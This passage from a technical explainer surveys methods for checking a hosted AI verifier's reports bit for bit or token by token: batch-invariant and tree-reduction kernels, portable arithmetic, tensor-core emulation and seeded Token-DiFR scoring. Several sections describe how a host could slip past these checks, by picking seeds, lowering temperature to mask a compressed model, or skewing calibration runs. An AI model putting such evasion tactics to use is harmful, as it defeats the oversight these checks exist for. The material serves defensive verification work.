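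The checker may have fewer GPUs than the host, however, and then the sums themselves split in different places. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, solve this by fixing the grouping of the entire sum. Their kernel divides the products into blocks and adds the block totals in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. With eight blocks, the sum is always

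((k₁ + k₂) + (k₃ + k₄)) + ((k₅ + k₆) + (k₇ + k₈))

One GPU can do the whole calculation, two can each compute one half, or four can each compute one of the inner pairs. The brackets stay the same, so the rounding does too. The method requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two.

In the earlier BF16 example, the tree sums 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 as (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) on one, two or four GPUs, and the result is 258 each time.

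Only the layers in which each GPU holds part of every sum need the new kernel. The researchers also had to write their own routine for combining totals, because NVIDIA's communication library uses a tree between machines but a chain among the GPUs inside each one. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, the method reduced the twelve different texts from Qwen3-8B to one for every problem. Three other models also gave a single text for each problem, and all the token probabilities the researchers compared were identical. They got the same result on a second type of GPU, but didn't compare the two types. They turned prefix caching off, so the tests don't cover cached prompts.

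On four H20 GPUs with 64 requests, replies took 22 to 63 per cent longer than with ordinary software. The batch-invariant kernels added 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree added 5 to 30. Much of the tree's slowdown came from a matrix multiplication kernel that ran at only 63 per cent of cuBLAS's speed, and the researchers expect further tuning to improve it.

### Choosing between the methods

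All four methods still require the checker to use the same type of chip, software version and kernel settings as the host. They differ in which other conditions the checker can ignore, and in the evidence that ignoring them is safe.

| Method | What repeats | Evidence | Measured cost | What the checker can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vosti | Logits and tokens | Machine-checked proof, tests | Slower than default vLLM and SGLang | Batches, chunks, cached prompts, prefill or decode |
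| LLM-42 | Tokens | Reasoning about fixed shapes, tests | Up to 11% of tokens recomputed in offline tests | Batches during decode |
| MarginGate | Tokens at temperature 0 | Tests | 9 to 85% more time | Batches during decode |
| Tree and batch-invariant kernels | Logits and tokens | Proof of the order of additions, tests | 22 to 63% more time | Batches, number of GPUs |

The strength of the evidence matters most when the checker finds a mismatch. A host that uses Vosti can't blame the mismatch on its load or cache state, because the proof rules both out. But with MarginGate, the host can always say that the threshold missed a flip, which the checker would have trouble disproving.

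Vosti is the strongest choice if the AI verifier fits on one GPU and Vosti supports it. For a large mixture-of-experts model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode with a fixed number of GPUs is more practical, as long as the parties test that exact model with chunked and cached prompts as well as different batches. The tree kernels are worth using only if the checker can't match the host's number of GPUs. LLM-42 suits a host that runs the AI verifier on the same server as ordinary customers' requests.

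A host with only a few hundred reports a day could also avoid special software by running the AI verifier on a separate machine, one request at a time, with all prompt caching off. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no differences in 277,280 tokens under those conditions. The results for one model also matched across separate machines with the same type of GPU but different driver versions. The host would lose the speed of batching, and the checker would have to generate the reply token by token as the host did, but neither would need a log of batches or cache contents.

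## Getting the same bits on different hardware

Every method described so far assumes that the checker has the same type of chip as the host, but the state with A100s doesn't. In *EigenAI*'s tests of deterministic inference software, outputs always matched between machines with the same type of GPU and never matched between an A100 and an H100. Even on one type of GPU, the developers first had to turn on error-correcting memory, because faulty memory had changed some results.

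The simplest solution is to buy an H100 or use one in a data centre that both sides have inspected. If a state can't do either, it can persuade the host to use arithmetic that gives the same bits on every chip, or it can emulate the host's chip in software.

### How tensor cores add

A tensor core doesn't add numbers one at a time. On an A100 working in BF16, each step adds eight products to a running total. Cankaya describes the step as follows:

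1. The tensor core multiplies the eight pairs of numbers exactly, without rounding.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total.
3. It shifts the other numbers to line up with the largest one, inside a window of 26 bits. Two of these bits are before the binary point and 24 are after it.
4. It drops any digits that fall off the end of the window.
5. It adds the nine numbers as integers, then cuts the total down to FP32, again by dropping digits.

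One instruction handles 16 products by performing two of these steps in a row. NVIDIA doesn't document any of this. The IEEE 754 standard doesn't settle it either, because it specifies the result of adding two numbers but not of adding nine at once.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning systems conference MLSys, found that the H100 instead adds the running total and all 16 products in a single step and keeps one more bit than the A100.

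Either difference can change a result, and the newer H100 is not always more accurate than the A100. Suppose the running total is 1 and the first two products are −1 and 2⁻²⁵, with all the others zero. The exact sum is 2⁻²⁵. The A100's window ends at 2⁻²⁴, so it drops the small product and gets 0, while the H100 keeps the extra bit and gets 2⁻²⁵. Now suppose the first product is −1, the ninth is 2⁻³⁰ and the others are zero. The A100 adds the first eight products to the total, gets 0, and then adds 2⁻³⁰ exactly. The H100 lines up all 17 numbers against the 1, drops the 2⁻³⁰ and gets 0.

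Published figures for the A100's internal precision range from 24 to 26 bits, but they appear to describe the same hardware. Badash and colleagues' figure of 24 matches the number of bits after the binary point, the 25 in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* would include one bit before the point, and Cankaya's 26 includes two.

Two chips with the same tensor-core arithmetic can still produce different results. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores in the L40S's generation, Ada Lovelace, add numbers in the same way as those in the A100's generation. When Cooper and colleagues ran a fixed tensor-core kernel on both chips, the results matched for all nine matrix shapes they tried, while the H100's results differed from both on all nine. But in Cankaya's tests with ordinary software, the A100 and the L40S gave different results, probably because cuBLAS used different kernels. A checker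 has to match both the chip's arithmetic and the kernel's order of additions.

### LayerCast

Rounding less coarsely can reduce the differences. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (earlier titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in BF16 to save memory, but converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them and does all the computation in FP32. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than storing everything in FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of problems diverged in the original tests.

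LayerCast still leaves matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, so none of the seven FP32 multiplications that Cooper and colleagues tested gave the same bits on all three GPUs (an A100, an L40S and an H100). The text still usually matches because the remaining differences are rarely large enough to swap the top two tokens.

Cooper and colleagues measured how rare such reversals should be. Let g be the gap between the top two logits. Across 2.6 million generated tokens, about 1 per cent had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. For small gaps, the share is roughly proportional to the size of the gap:

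P(g ≤ x) ≈ ρx

where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17. Moving to another type of chip shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16, but by only 0.000018 to 0.000036 with LayerCast.

A shift of size d reverses the top two tokens only if g is smaller than d and the shift goes in the right direction, which happens about half the time. The chance of a flip at any one token is therefore about ρd/2. With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.3 per cent in BF16, which gives a 600-token reply an 85 per cent chance of changing somewhere. With LayerCast, the same reply has about a 0.1 per cent chance of changing. This estimate is rough because it treats every shift as equal to the median. Cooper and colleagues' version uses the full range of shifts and typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they observed.

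Ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but no amount of extra precision eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. In BF16, the models produced different text on different GPUs for 31 to 100 per cent of problems, compared with 0 to 0.51 per cent with LayerCast.

LayerCast may be good enough for a checker who compares only the text, but it doesn't help one who compares hashes. With LayerCast, two different chips agreed on every bit of the measured gap at only 2 to 4 per cent of positions.

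Parties who agree on FP32 also have to check that they are getting it. NVIDIA's GPUs usually run "FP32" matrix multiplications on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which cuts each input's fraction from 23 bits to 10. PyTorch, the library that most inference programs use, has a switch to prevent this, but it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch on every machine, and a Triton kernel without its own precision setting still gave exactly the TF32 result in all nine of their test cases.

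### ReproFuse

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse (September 2026), replaces LayerCast's matrix multiplications with kernels that perform the same operations in the same order on every GPU. It covers the linear layers, which multiply activations by weights and account for most of the model's arithmetic.

ReproFuse never uses the tensor cores and does all its multiplications with fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. The IEEE 754 standard determines the result to the last bit. The general-purpose cores on NVIDIA's GPUs follow it, so an A100 and an H100 return the same bits for the same three numbers.

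The FMAs also have to happen in the same order, so ReproFuse chooses its tile sizes and number of splits from the shape of the matrices alone. In kernels built for speed, these choices also depend on the chip. The three GPUs in the tests have 108, 142 and 114 cores, and a common rule for keeping them busy would divide the same sum into two, eight and 16 pieces. ReproFuse divides the sum at the same points on every chip, saves the partial totals and adds them in a fixed order.

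It also rules out autotuning. When Cooper and colleagues let an autotuner choose the number format too, it switched back to TF32 on the tensor cores in 26 of 27 tests.

With these rules, all seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, the L40S and the H100. In tests of whole models, the text matched across the three chips for every problem but one. The exception was a math question for Qwen3-4B, where two tokens were exactly tied on the H100 and differed by less than four millionths on the other two GPUs. The final answer was still the same on all three.

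Cooper and colleagues traced the mismatch to attention in the model's first layer, where the H100's result differed by about 0.00000006. ReproFuse doesn't change attention, and vLLM used a different attention kernel on the H100. Fixing the order of additions in attention might not be enough, because attention also computes exponentials, and chips differ in how they approximate them.

ReproFuse made the measured logit gaps identical at 98.4 per cent of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6 per cent in comparisons with the H100. The state with A100s could therefore expect to reproduce the text of the host's report, but not the hash of a late hidden state.

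Replaying the reply in a single pass can also change the bits, because ReproFuse is batch-invariant only up to 64 rows and switches to a second kernel configuration above that. If the host generated its reply in a batch of 41, a checker who processes all 6,000 tokens at once will use the other configuration and probably get slightly different logits. To get the same bits in the linear layers, the checker has to feed in the tokens at most 64 at a time.

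### What ReproFuse costs the host

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of each layer's weights to memory and then reads it back. ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the kernel, which halves the weight data it reads. This reduction matters most in decode.

The host will care more about how ReproFuse compares with ordinary BF16 inference. Cooper and colleagues chart the running times of both but don't state a ratio. The closest ratios they give are for the same kernel running in TF32 on the tensor cores, which was typically 2.4 times as fast as ReproFuse's kernel on decode-sized matrices and 5.6 times as fast on prefill-sized ones. BF16 tensor-core kernels are generally faster than TF32 ones, so the host's matrix multiplications would probably slow down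 by more than this.

Almost all of this slowdown comes from not using the tensor cores. Fixing the tile sizes and splits made the multiplications a median of only 1.4 per cent slower than the best configuration for each chip. Without tensor cores, the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of five layer types in one decode test, even though the H100 can read memory more than twice as fast.

Each test used a single GPU, so ReproFuse would need something like the tree method to match results across different numbers of GPUs. In principle, the approach should work on any chip that implements FMA correctly, including chips from other manufacturers, but Cooper and colleagues leave that for future work.

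### Integer-only inference

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of rounding order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes an inference engine that uses no floating-point numbers while the model is running. The engine converts each weight to an integer of about 19 bits in advance, looks up exponentials in a table and computes square roots with integer operations. Totals that become too large wrap around, rather than stopping at the maximum as they do in Baker and colleagues' example, so the order of additions still doesn't matter.

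Karim's engine uses integers, but to guarantee the same bits it also has to specify the width of every integer, how to round when it rescales a number, and what to do when two experts in a mixture-of-experts layer have the same score.

Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets, and got the same hash of the logits on both. The engine also ran GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 107 billion weights, divided among three machines. The hash at every layer matched the one from a single-machine run. There is much less evidence for GPUs, because Karim compared only one matrix multiplication on a CPU and an Apple GPU.

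The integers for GLM-4.5-Air take up 427 gigabytes, twice as much as the same weights in BF16. The engine is also slow. Even at its fastest settings, it took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

The integer version is also a slightly different model. Over those 512 tokens, its top choice agreed with the floating-point version's at 509 positions, and the other three were near ties. So the checker can't use it to test a report the host produced with ordinary software. Both states would have to adopt the integer version as the AI verifier from the start, and evaluate its judgement separately.

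Cryptographic proofs of inference also need exact integers. *Sable* (2026) defines integer versions of several Qwen models with up to about 32 billion weights, including a mixture-of-experts model, and finds that some integer steps reduce accuracy.

### How Hawkeye discovers a chip's arithmetic

With emulation, the host keeps running its usual kernels on its tensor cores, and the checker uses another program to calculate what those tensor cores must have produced. Whoever writes that program has to work out how the tensor cores round.

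Badash and colleagues do this with inputs designed to reveal one property at a time. Their tests multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so each output is a starting total plus 16 products.

To find out which numbers the chip adds together first, researchers give a group of them large values that cancel out, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and make every other number tiny. Then they repeat the multiplication with the group set to zero. If the chip adds the group by itself first, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and both runs give the same bits. Otherwise, the large values push some of the tiny ones out of the window of bits the chip keeps, and the results differ. On the A100's generation, the only group of two or more numbers that gave matching bits was the starting total and the first eight products, which revealed the two-step design. On the H100's generation, the same tests indicated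 a single step.

In another test, the researchers measure the window by adding the products 1, −1 and 2⁻ᶜ, increasing c until 2⁻ᶜ disappears from the result. On the A100's generation, the largest c at which it still appeared was 24.

They then checked what the chip does with digits beyond that point. When the small product was 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, one and a half times the smallest number the window can hold, the chip returned 2⁻²⁴. The usual rounding rule would have rounded up to 2⁻²³, so this was evidence that the chip drops the extra digits.

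BF16 needed further tests because its exponents cover a wide range. For example, the product of two BF16 numbers can exceed the largest number that FP32 can hold. In tests, the tensor core still got the right total if another product in the same step canceled the excess.

Badash and colleagues built a simulator from these findings, and its results matched those of real GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random block multiplications. The simulator also reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but each one took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class Apple processor, depending on the chip and number format. At that speed, the matrix multiplications for a 6,000-token request to a model with four billion weights would take about five hours. The researchers hadn't optimised the code, and suggest a version using integer arithmetic on a GPU would be faster.

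Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to later work.

### Cankaya's emulator

Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts every bit of the intermediate results inside a language model. It takes its descriptions of tensor cores from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) by Khattak and Mikaitis and *Bit-Accurate Modeling of GPU Matrix Multiply-Accumulate Units* (2026) by Xie and colleagues, which provided profiles for four generations of NVIDIA chips. Both papers also cover AMD's equivalent.

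The emulator also has to reproduce the results of the GPU's special circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya ran these circuits on real GPUs and saved the results in tables. The table for powers of two covers every possible 32-bit input and takes up four gigabytes. Once the checker has the tables, it no longer needs the GPU.

Predicting which kernel cuBLAS will use is harder, because the library is proprietary and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. But cuBLAS includes a function that returns the kernel it would use for a given matrix shape, and Cankaya used it to make a catalogue for each type of GPU. Cataloguing the shapes for one model takes minutes, and hundreds of thousands of shapes fit into a few megabytes. The catalogued kernels add numbers in only four patterns, so the emulator needs only four versions of the addition code.

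The catalogue matters because two libraries can give different results on the same GPU. On an L40 with a 256-token text, NVIDIA's kernel libraries cuBLAS and CUTLASS disagreed on 71 per cent of the outputs of one matrix multiplication, although typically by only one or two units in the last digit.

Attention took the most work. Cankaya emulated FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel that reads the cached tokens in blocks. For each block i, it updates the highest score so far, mᵢ, and a running sum of the weights:

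lᵢ = lᵢ₋₁ × 2^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) + Σ 2^(s − mᵢ)

where the sum runs over the scores s in that block. If a block contains a new highest score, the first term scales down the earlier sum to match. The emulator has to follow the same blocks in the same order, and it uses the saved tables for the powers of two.

Even then, the bits didn't match until Cankaya accounted for the compiler. NVIDIA's compiler had combined the rescaling of the old sum with the addition of the block's first weight into a single FMA, which rounds once instead of twice. A checker couldn't infer this from the formula. In RMSNorm, the compiler had replaced a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, and the order of additions depended on the version of PyTorch.

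Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward network, the part of each block that follows attention, the emulator's results matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit. For an attention block with a 4,000-token text, the emulator matched an A100 on all 71 million intermediate numbers compared. For the complete model, with all 36 blocks run in sequence, it matched an A100 on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

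These results show that the state with A100s doesn't need an H100 to calculate what an H100 should produce. They don't yet amount to a working check of the host's report, for several reasons:

- The AI verifier might be a mixture-of-experts model, which the emulator doesn't support. Cankaya read through Qwen3's mixture-of-experts code and found no operation that would need a new kind of emulation, but nobody has demonstrated it.
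- On the H100, cuBLAS sometimes uses a proprietary family of kernels called nvjet for short texts. With 100 tokens, 37.9 per cent of the outputs of one matrix multiplication differed from the emulator's prediction. There were no differences at 250 tokens or more.
- The published tests process a whole text in one pass. A decode step for 41 requests has only 41 rows, so cuBLAS may use nvjet kernels there even when the texts are long.
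- The emulator supports only NVIDIA chips, and it reproduces particular versions of the attention kernel and other software. A new chip needs a new profile, and a software update may need new emulation code.

Researchers could probably solve the nvjet problem by studying those kernels with the same kind of tests that revealed how the tensor cores behave. The host could also agree to use CUTLASS, whose results the emulator matched at every length on the H100.

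### Who pays and who has to cooperate

The two approaches give the extra work to different parties. Portable arithmetic slows down every request the host runs, but the checker can use an ordinary inference program on its own GPUs. With emulation, the host only has to keep a record of each run, but the checker's computation is far slower. The checker has to repeat only a small random sample, though, and Cankaya estimates that a few hundred CPUs at most would be enough.

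| Method | What the host changes | Who bears most of the cost | What matched on different hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Computes in FP32 | Host | Text on more than 99% of problems |
| ReproFuse | Gives up tensor cores in linear layers | Host | Text on all but one problem; bits in linear layers |
| Karim's integer engine | Runs an integer version of the model | Host and checker | All output bits on two types of CPU |
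| Cankaya's emulator | Nothing, but keeps a full record | Checker | All bits of Qwen3-4B on short texts; single blocks on longer ones |

The host must agree to use portable arithmetic before the run. If it used ordinary BF16 kernels last month, the state can't use ReproFuse to check its reports of those runs. The state can emulate the kernels instead, provided the host kept a full record at the time.

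Emulation, unlike portable arithmetic, also preserves evidence of which hardware the host used. Ordinary results depend on the chip and software that produced them, so a host that secretly used a different GPU would usually fail a bit-exact check. With fully portable arithmetic, every chip gives the same result, so the check can't detect which one the host used. That would be a drawback if the agreement also limits which chips the host may use.

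If an AI verifier judges only a few hundred reports a day, the host can probably run it with ReproFuse on a dedicated machine. The state with A100s could then re-run any report at reasonable speed and expect the same words. Emulation is better for checking a data centre's ordinary workload, which portable arithmetic would slow too much. It is also better for a dispute over a single verdict, where the calculation can take days and only identical bits will settle the argument.

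Neither approach has yet produced identical bits on an A100 and an H100 for a large mixture-of-experts model spread over several GPUs. If the AI verifier is such a model, the state with A100s would have to accept small differences and decide how large they may be.

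## Checking output tokens against a shared random seed

A checker who can't reproduce the host's computation bit for bit can still compare output tokens. If the state with A100s does a teacher-forced replay, its logits will be slightly off, but usually not by enough to change which token the model picks. However, the model picks tokens at random, and at temperature 1 an honest run could have produced thousands of different replies, so the checker also needs to know how each random draw came out. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues solve this with a random seed that the host and the checker share.

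### Gumbel-Max sampling

Inference programs draw tokens in two main ways, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the inverse transform. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains it. vLLM uses the Gumbel-Max trick, which draws a separate random number gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest noisy score

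sᵢ = zᵢ + T gᵢ

where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The noise is gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. About 98 per cent of the values fall between −1.5 and 5.

Both methods give every token the same chance. The highest noisy score belongs to the token with the smallest value of

wᵢ = (−ln uᵢ) / exp(zᵢ / T)

which behaves like a random waiting time. Doubling exp(zᵢ / T) halves the average wait, and the chance that a token finishes first is its own exp(zᵢ / T) divided by the total for all tokens. That is the probability formula given earlier for ordinary sampling.

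All the noise comes from the seed. In Rinberg and colleagues' version, the software hashes the seed together with the token's position, so a checker can regenerate the noise for the 600th token without repeating the first 599 draws. Once the seed is fixed, only one token can have the highest noisy score at each position, and rounding can change which token that is only if two scores are nearly tied. When the host and the checker disagree, Karvonen and colleagues typically find only two or three possible tokens.

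The host mustn't be free to choose the seed. If the AI verifier has a 3 per cent chance of outputting "compliant" and the host tries 100 seeds, the host has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that produces "compliant", and that run would pass the check. To prevent this, each state could commit to a random number in advance and reveal it once the host has fixed the input. The seed would then be a hash of the two numbers.

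### The Token-DiFR score

Token-DiFR (the name stands for "divergence from reference") measures how far the reported token fell short of the checker's own pick. Let t be the reported token and b the token with the highest noisy score in the checker's replay. The score is

D = min(s_b − s_t, Δ)

where Δ is a maximum that stops a few extreme values from dominating an average. The score is zero if the tokens match. Because the temperature multiplies the noise and leaves the logits alone, the score is in logit units at every temperature.

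Suppose the AI verifier is about to generate the token after "The power readings are" at temperature 1, and only three tokens are plausible. The table shows the checker's calculation.

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Noisy score | Token-DiFR score if the host reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | 20.125 | −0.30 | 19.825 | 0.025 |
| unusual | 19.500 | 0.35 | 19.850 | 0 |
| normal | 16.500 | −0.75 | 15.750 | 4.1 |

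The checker would have picked "unusual". If the host reported "consistent", the score is only 0.025. One BF16 step in a single logit, from 20.125 to 20.25, would have made the host's chip pick "consistent", so this is a benign near tie. If the host reported "normal", rounding would have to account for about 33 such steps.

The seed lets the checker know that this draw didn't produce "normal". Without it, the host could claim to have sampled the token by chance, because the model gives it a probability of 1.7 per cent and some tokens that unlikely do come up in a long reply.

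Most services also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A top-k rule keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and a top-p rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.95, "consistent" and "unusual" have a combined probability of 98 per cent, so the rule discards "normal". If the host reports "normal" anyway, its score is infinite, and the checker caps it at the maximum.

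Rounding can push a token across the edge of this filter, which can give an honest host a very high score. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the checker's filter excluded roughly one in 2,000 reported tokens. The opposite error occurs when the host's filter drops a token that the checker's filter keeps. If the noise strongly favoured that token, the score is large but finite. This probably explains why about one honest token in 100,000 scored above 4. It is also consistent with a test in which the 99th percentile of the scores rose from zero to 1.12 when the host used a top-p of 0.85 instead of 0.95. A checker should therefore look at how close the tokens were to the edge of the filter before treating a single high score as evidence of tampering.

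### The DiFR experiments

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in nine configurations. The reference configuration ran vLLM on one H200 in BF16, with temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. Four honest variants ran the same model on four H200s, on one A100, on four A100s, and in Transformers on an H200. The other four configurations each had one fault: weights compressed to 4 bits, a KV cache compressed to FP8, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The researchers give the total as about a million tokens per configuration, but their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

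The checker always used the reference configuration and replayed each text in a single pass. The paper reports that over 98 per cent of tokens matched. For the two smaller models the share was 99 per cent in every honest variant, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it fell to 97 per cent on one A100 and 95 per cent in Transformers.

A high match rate is weak evidence that the inference was run as claimed. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise can't change the result. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 92 or 93 per cent. Almost all the evidence of cheating comes from a small share of the tokens, so the checker has to combine scores from many tokens.

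### Calibration on honest runs

The checker can't calculate in advance how large an honest score should be, so it has to measure this for each model. Calibration works as follows:

1. Someone runs the correct model on trusted hardware, in every configuration that the parties consider acceptable.
2. The checker replays these runs and scores every token.
3. It averages the scores over batches of a fixed number of tokens.
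4. It sets a threshold that only a small share of the honest batches exceed, such as 1 per cent.
5. It flags a batch from the host if the average is above the threshold.

Only high averages count against the host. A host whose chip matches the checker's will score lower than the average for honest hosts, and that isn't suspicious.

Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds on half of the tokens and tested them on the other half. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens, about half of a typical reply.

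That figure includes thresholds that would flag many honest batches, and rival states can't tolerate many false accusations. The table gives a stricter figure on the same scale, counting only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches. The honest runs come from vLLM on both types of GPU.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
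| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

By this measure, reliably detecting 4-bit weights takes between 300 and 1,000 tokens, and detecting the compressed cache takes thousands. At 600 tokens per reply, a batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 17 replies. The checker would know that something was wrong with the batch, but not which replies to distrust.

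Averaging token scores works well for detecting a fault that affects every token slightly, but poorly for detecting one forged word. The result depends heavily on the maximum score allowed for each token. Karvonen and colleagues found that setting this maximum at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally worked well for compressed models. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 0.13, so a forged verdict that scored 4.1 would count as 0.13 and raise the average of a 600-token reply by only 0.0002. The checker should therefore also score the verdict token by itself.

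The researchers simulated something similar with a bug that replaced 1 per cent of draws with a random choice between the top two tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average missed the bug, but averaging only the scores at or above the 99.99th percentile detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. These extra statistics take almost no compute once the checker has the logits, so it can calculate several at once, as long as it calibrates the threshold for the whole set.

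### How pooled hardware widens the tolerance

No batch size in the table was large enough to detect the change in temperature, and the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show why. For each run, one token in 100 scored above the first figure and one in 1,000 scored above the second.

| Run | Tokens matching (%) | Exceeded by 1 in 100 | Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 (same as the checker) | 99.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
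| Honest, four H200s | 98 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Honest, four A100s | 98 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97 | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Honest, Transformers on an H200 | 95 | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| FP8 KV cache | 96 | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 93 | 1.35 | 3.07 |

A host that secretly uses a temperature of 1.1 gets lower scores than an honest host with an A100. The definition of the score explains this. The host reports token t because z_t + 1.1g_t is at least as large as z_b + 1.1g_b. The checker calculates the same sums with 1.0 in place of 1.1, so

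s_b − s_t ≤ 0.1 × (g_t − g_b)

and two noise values seldom differ by more than 5, which keeps nearly all the scores below 0.5. In the experiment, only about one token in 10,000 exceeded 0.51. If the checker has to accept what an A100 does honestly, it can't object to scores this small.

When all the honest runs used the checker's H200 set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal the change in temperature. Adding the Transformers runs to the pool made even the compressed cache hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main results because the differences were too large to treat as noise. The statistical method did not require that decision, and the choice of which runs count as honest determines how much a host can change without being detected.

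The parties can keep the tolerance narrow by calibrating for one pair of configurations instead of a pool. If the host declares that it uses a single H100 with a particular version of vLLM, the other state needs to know only how honest runs on that set-up score when replayed on its own A100s. Pooling makes sense for a customer who doesn't know what hardware a service uses, but under an agreement the host has to record its hardware.

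Newer measurements also support separate calibration. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest replies from each of four models with the same seed. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens didn't match. At least one mismatch occurred in 41 per cent of replies from Llama-3.2-3B and 87 per cent from the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B. The mismatches were concentrated in near ties. In the closest group, 10 to 40 per cent of tokens differed, depending on the model, compared with under 0.1 per cent in the group with the widest gaps. The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the mismatch rate of the other two, but four models are too few to show that expert routing caused the difference.

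The honest runs must come from someone the checker trusts. A host that supplies its own runs could use a slightly degraded model during calibration, which would raise the threshold and let it keep using that model afterwards. The state with A100s could instead generate the runs in a neutral data centre that has an H100. It would need the H100 only for the initial calibration and whenever the host changed its software.

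Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method for ordinary use. The checker deliberately introduces a small fault, such as an FP8 cache, into one reference set-up and accepts anything that scores no worse than that set-up. Between rivals, this would in effect allow the host to compress its cache.

### Cross-entropy and distribution tests

If the host can't or won't share its seed, the checker can measure how surprising each reported token is by computing its cross-entropy. This is −ln p, where p is the probability that the checker's model gives the token. In the earlier example it is 0.45 for "consistent", 1.07 for "unusual" and 4.07 for "normal". A compressed model picks unlikely tokens slightly more often than the original model would, which raises the average cross-entropy.

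A host can cancel that rise by lowering the temperature, which makes the model select the most likely tokens more often. On Qwen3-8B, average cross-entropy was 0.38 for the reference and 0.40 with 4-bit weights. At a temperature of 0.89, the 4-bit model's average fell to 0.37, so the checker would see nothing suspicious. In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, detectors based on cross-entropy did little better than chance. Lowering the temperature doesn't work against Token-DiFR, because it changes which token a given random draw selects. The 4-bit Qwen3-8B's average Token-DiFR score rose from 0.05 to 0.06.

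Cross-entropy also varies with the content of the output. A correct list of consecutive numbers has a much lower average than a correct list of random ones, so a checker would have to compare similar outputs. Detecting compressed models this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR needs. But cross-entropy did detect the temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed with pooled hardware, because a higher temperature raises the average. A checker that has the seed should calculate both measures.

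Other tests compare whole distributions of text. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets could have the same source. It doesn't need access to logits. In the rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, the checker takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from its own copy for each prompt, then looks at where the service's reply ranks among them. That test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, while Token-DiFR detected such differences within a few thousand tokens.

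These tests suit a customer who wants to check whether a service has quietly switched models, but they are much less useful to the two states, which care about one verdict on one facility. Rinberg and colleagues point out that similar distributions don't show that any particular reply is correct. A host could run the AI verifier properly on 99 reports and forge the hundredth, and the distribution would hardly change.

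### Checks at temperature 0

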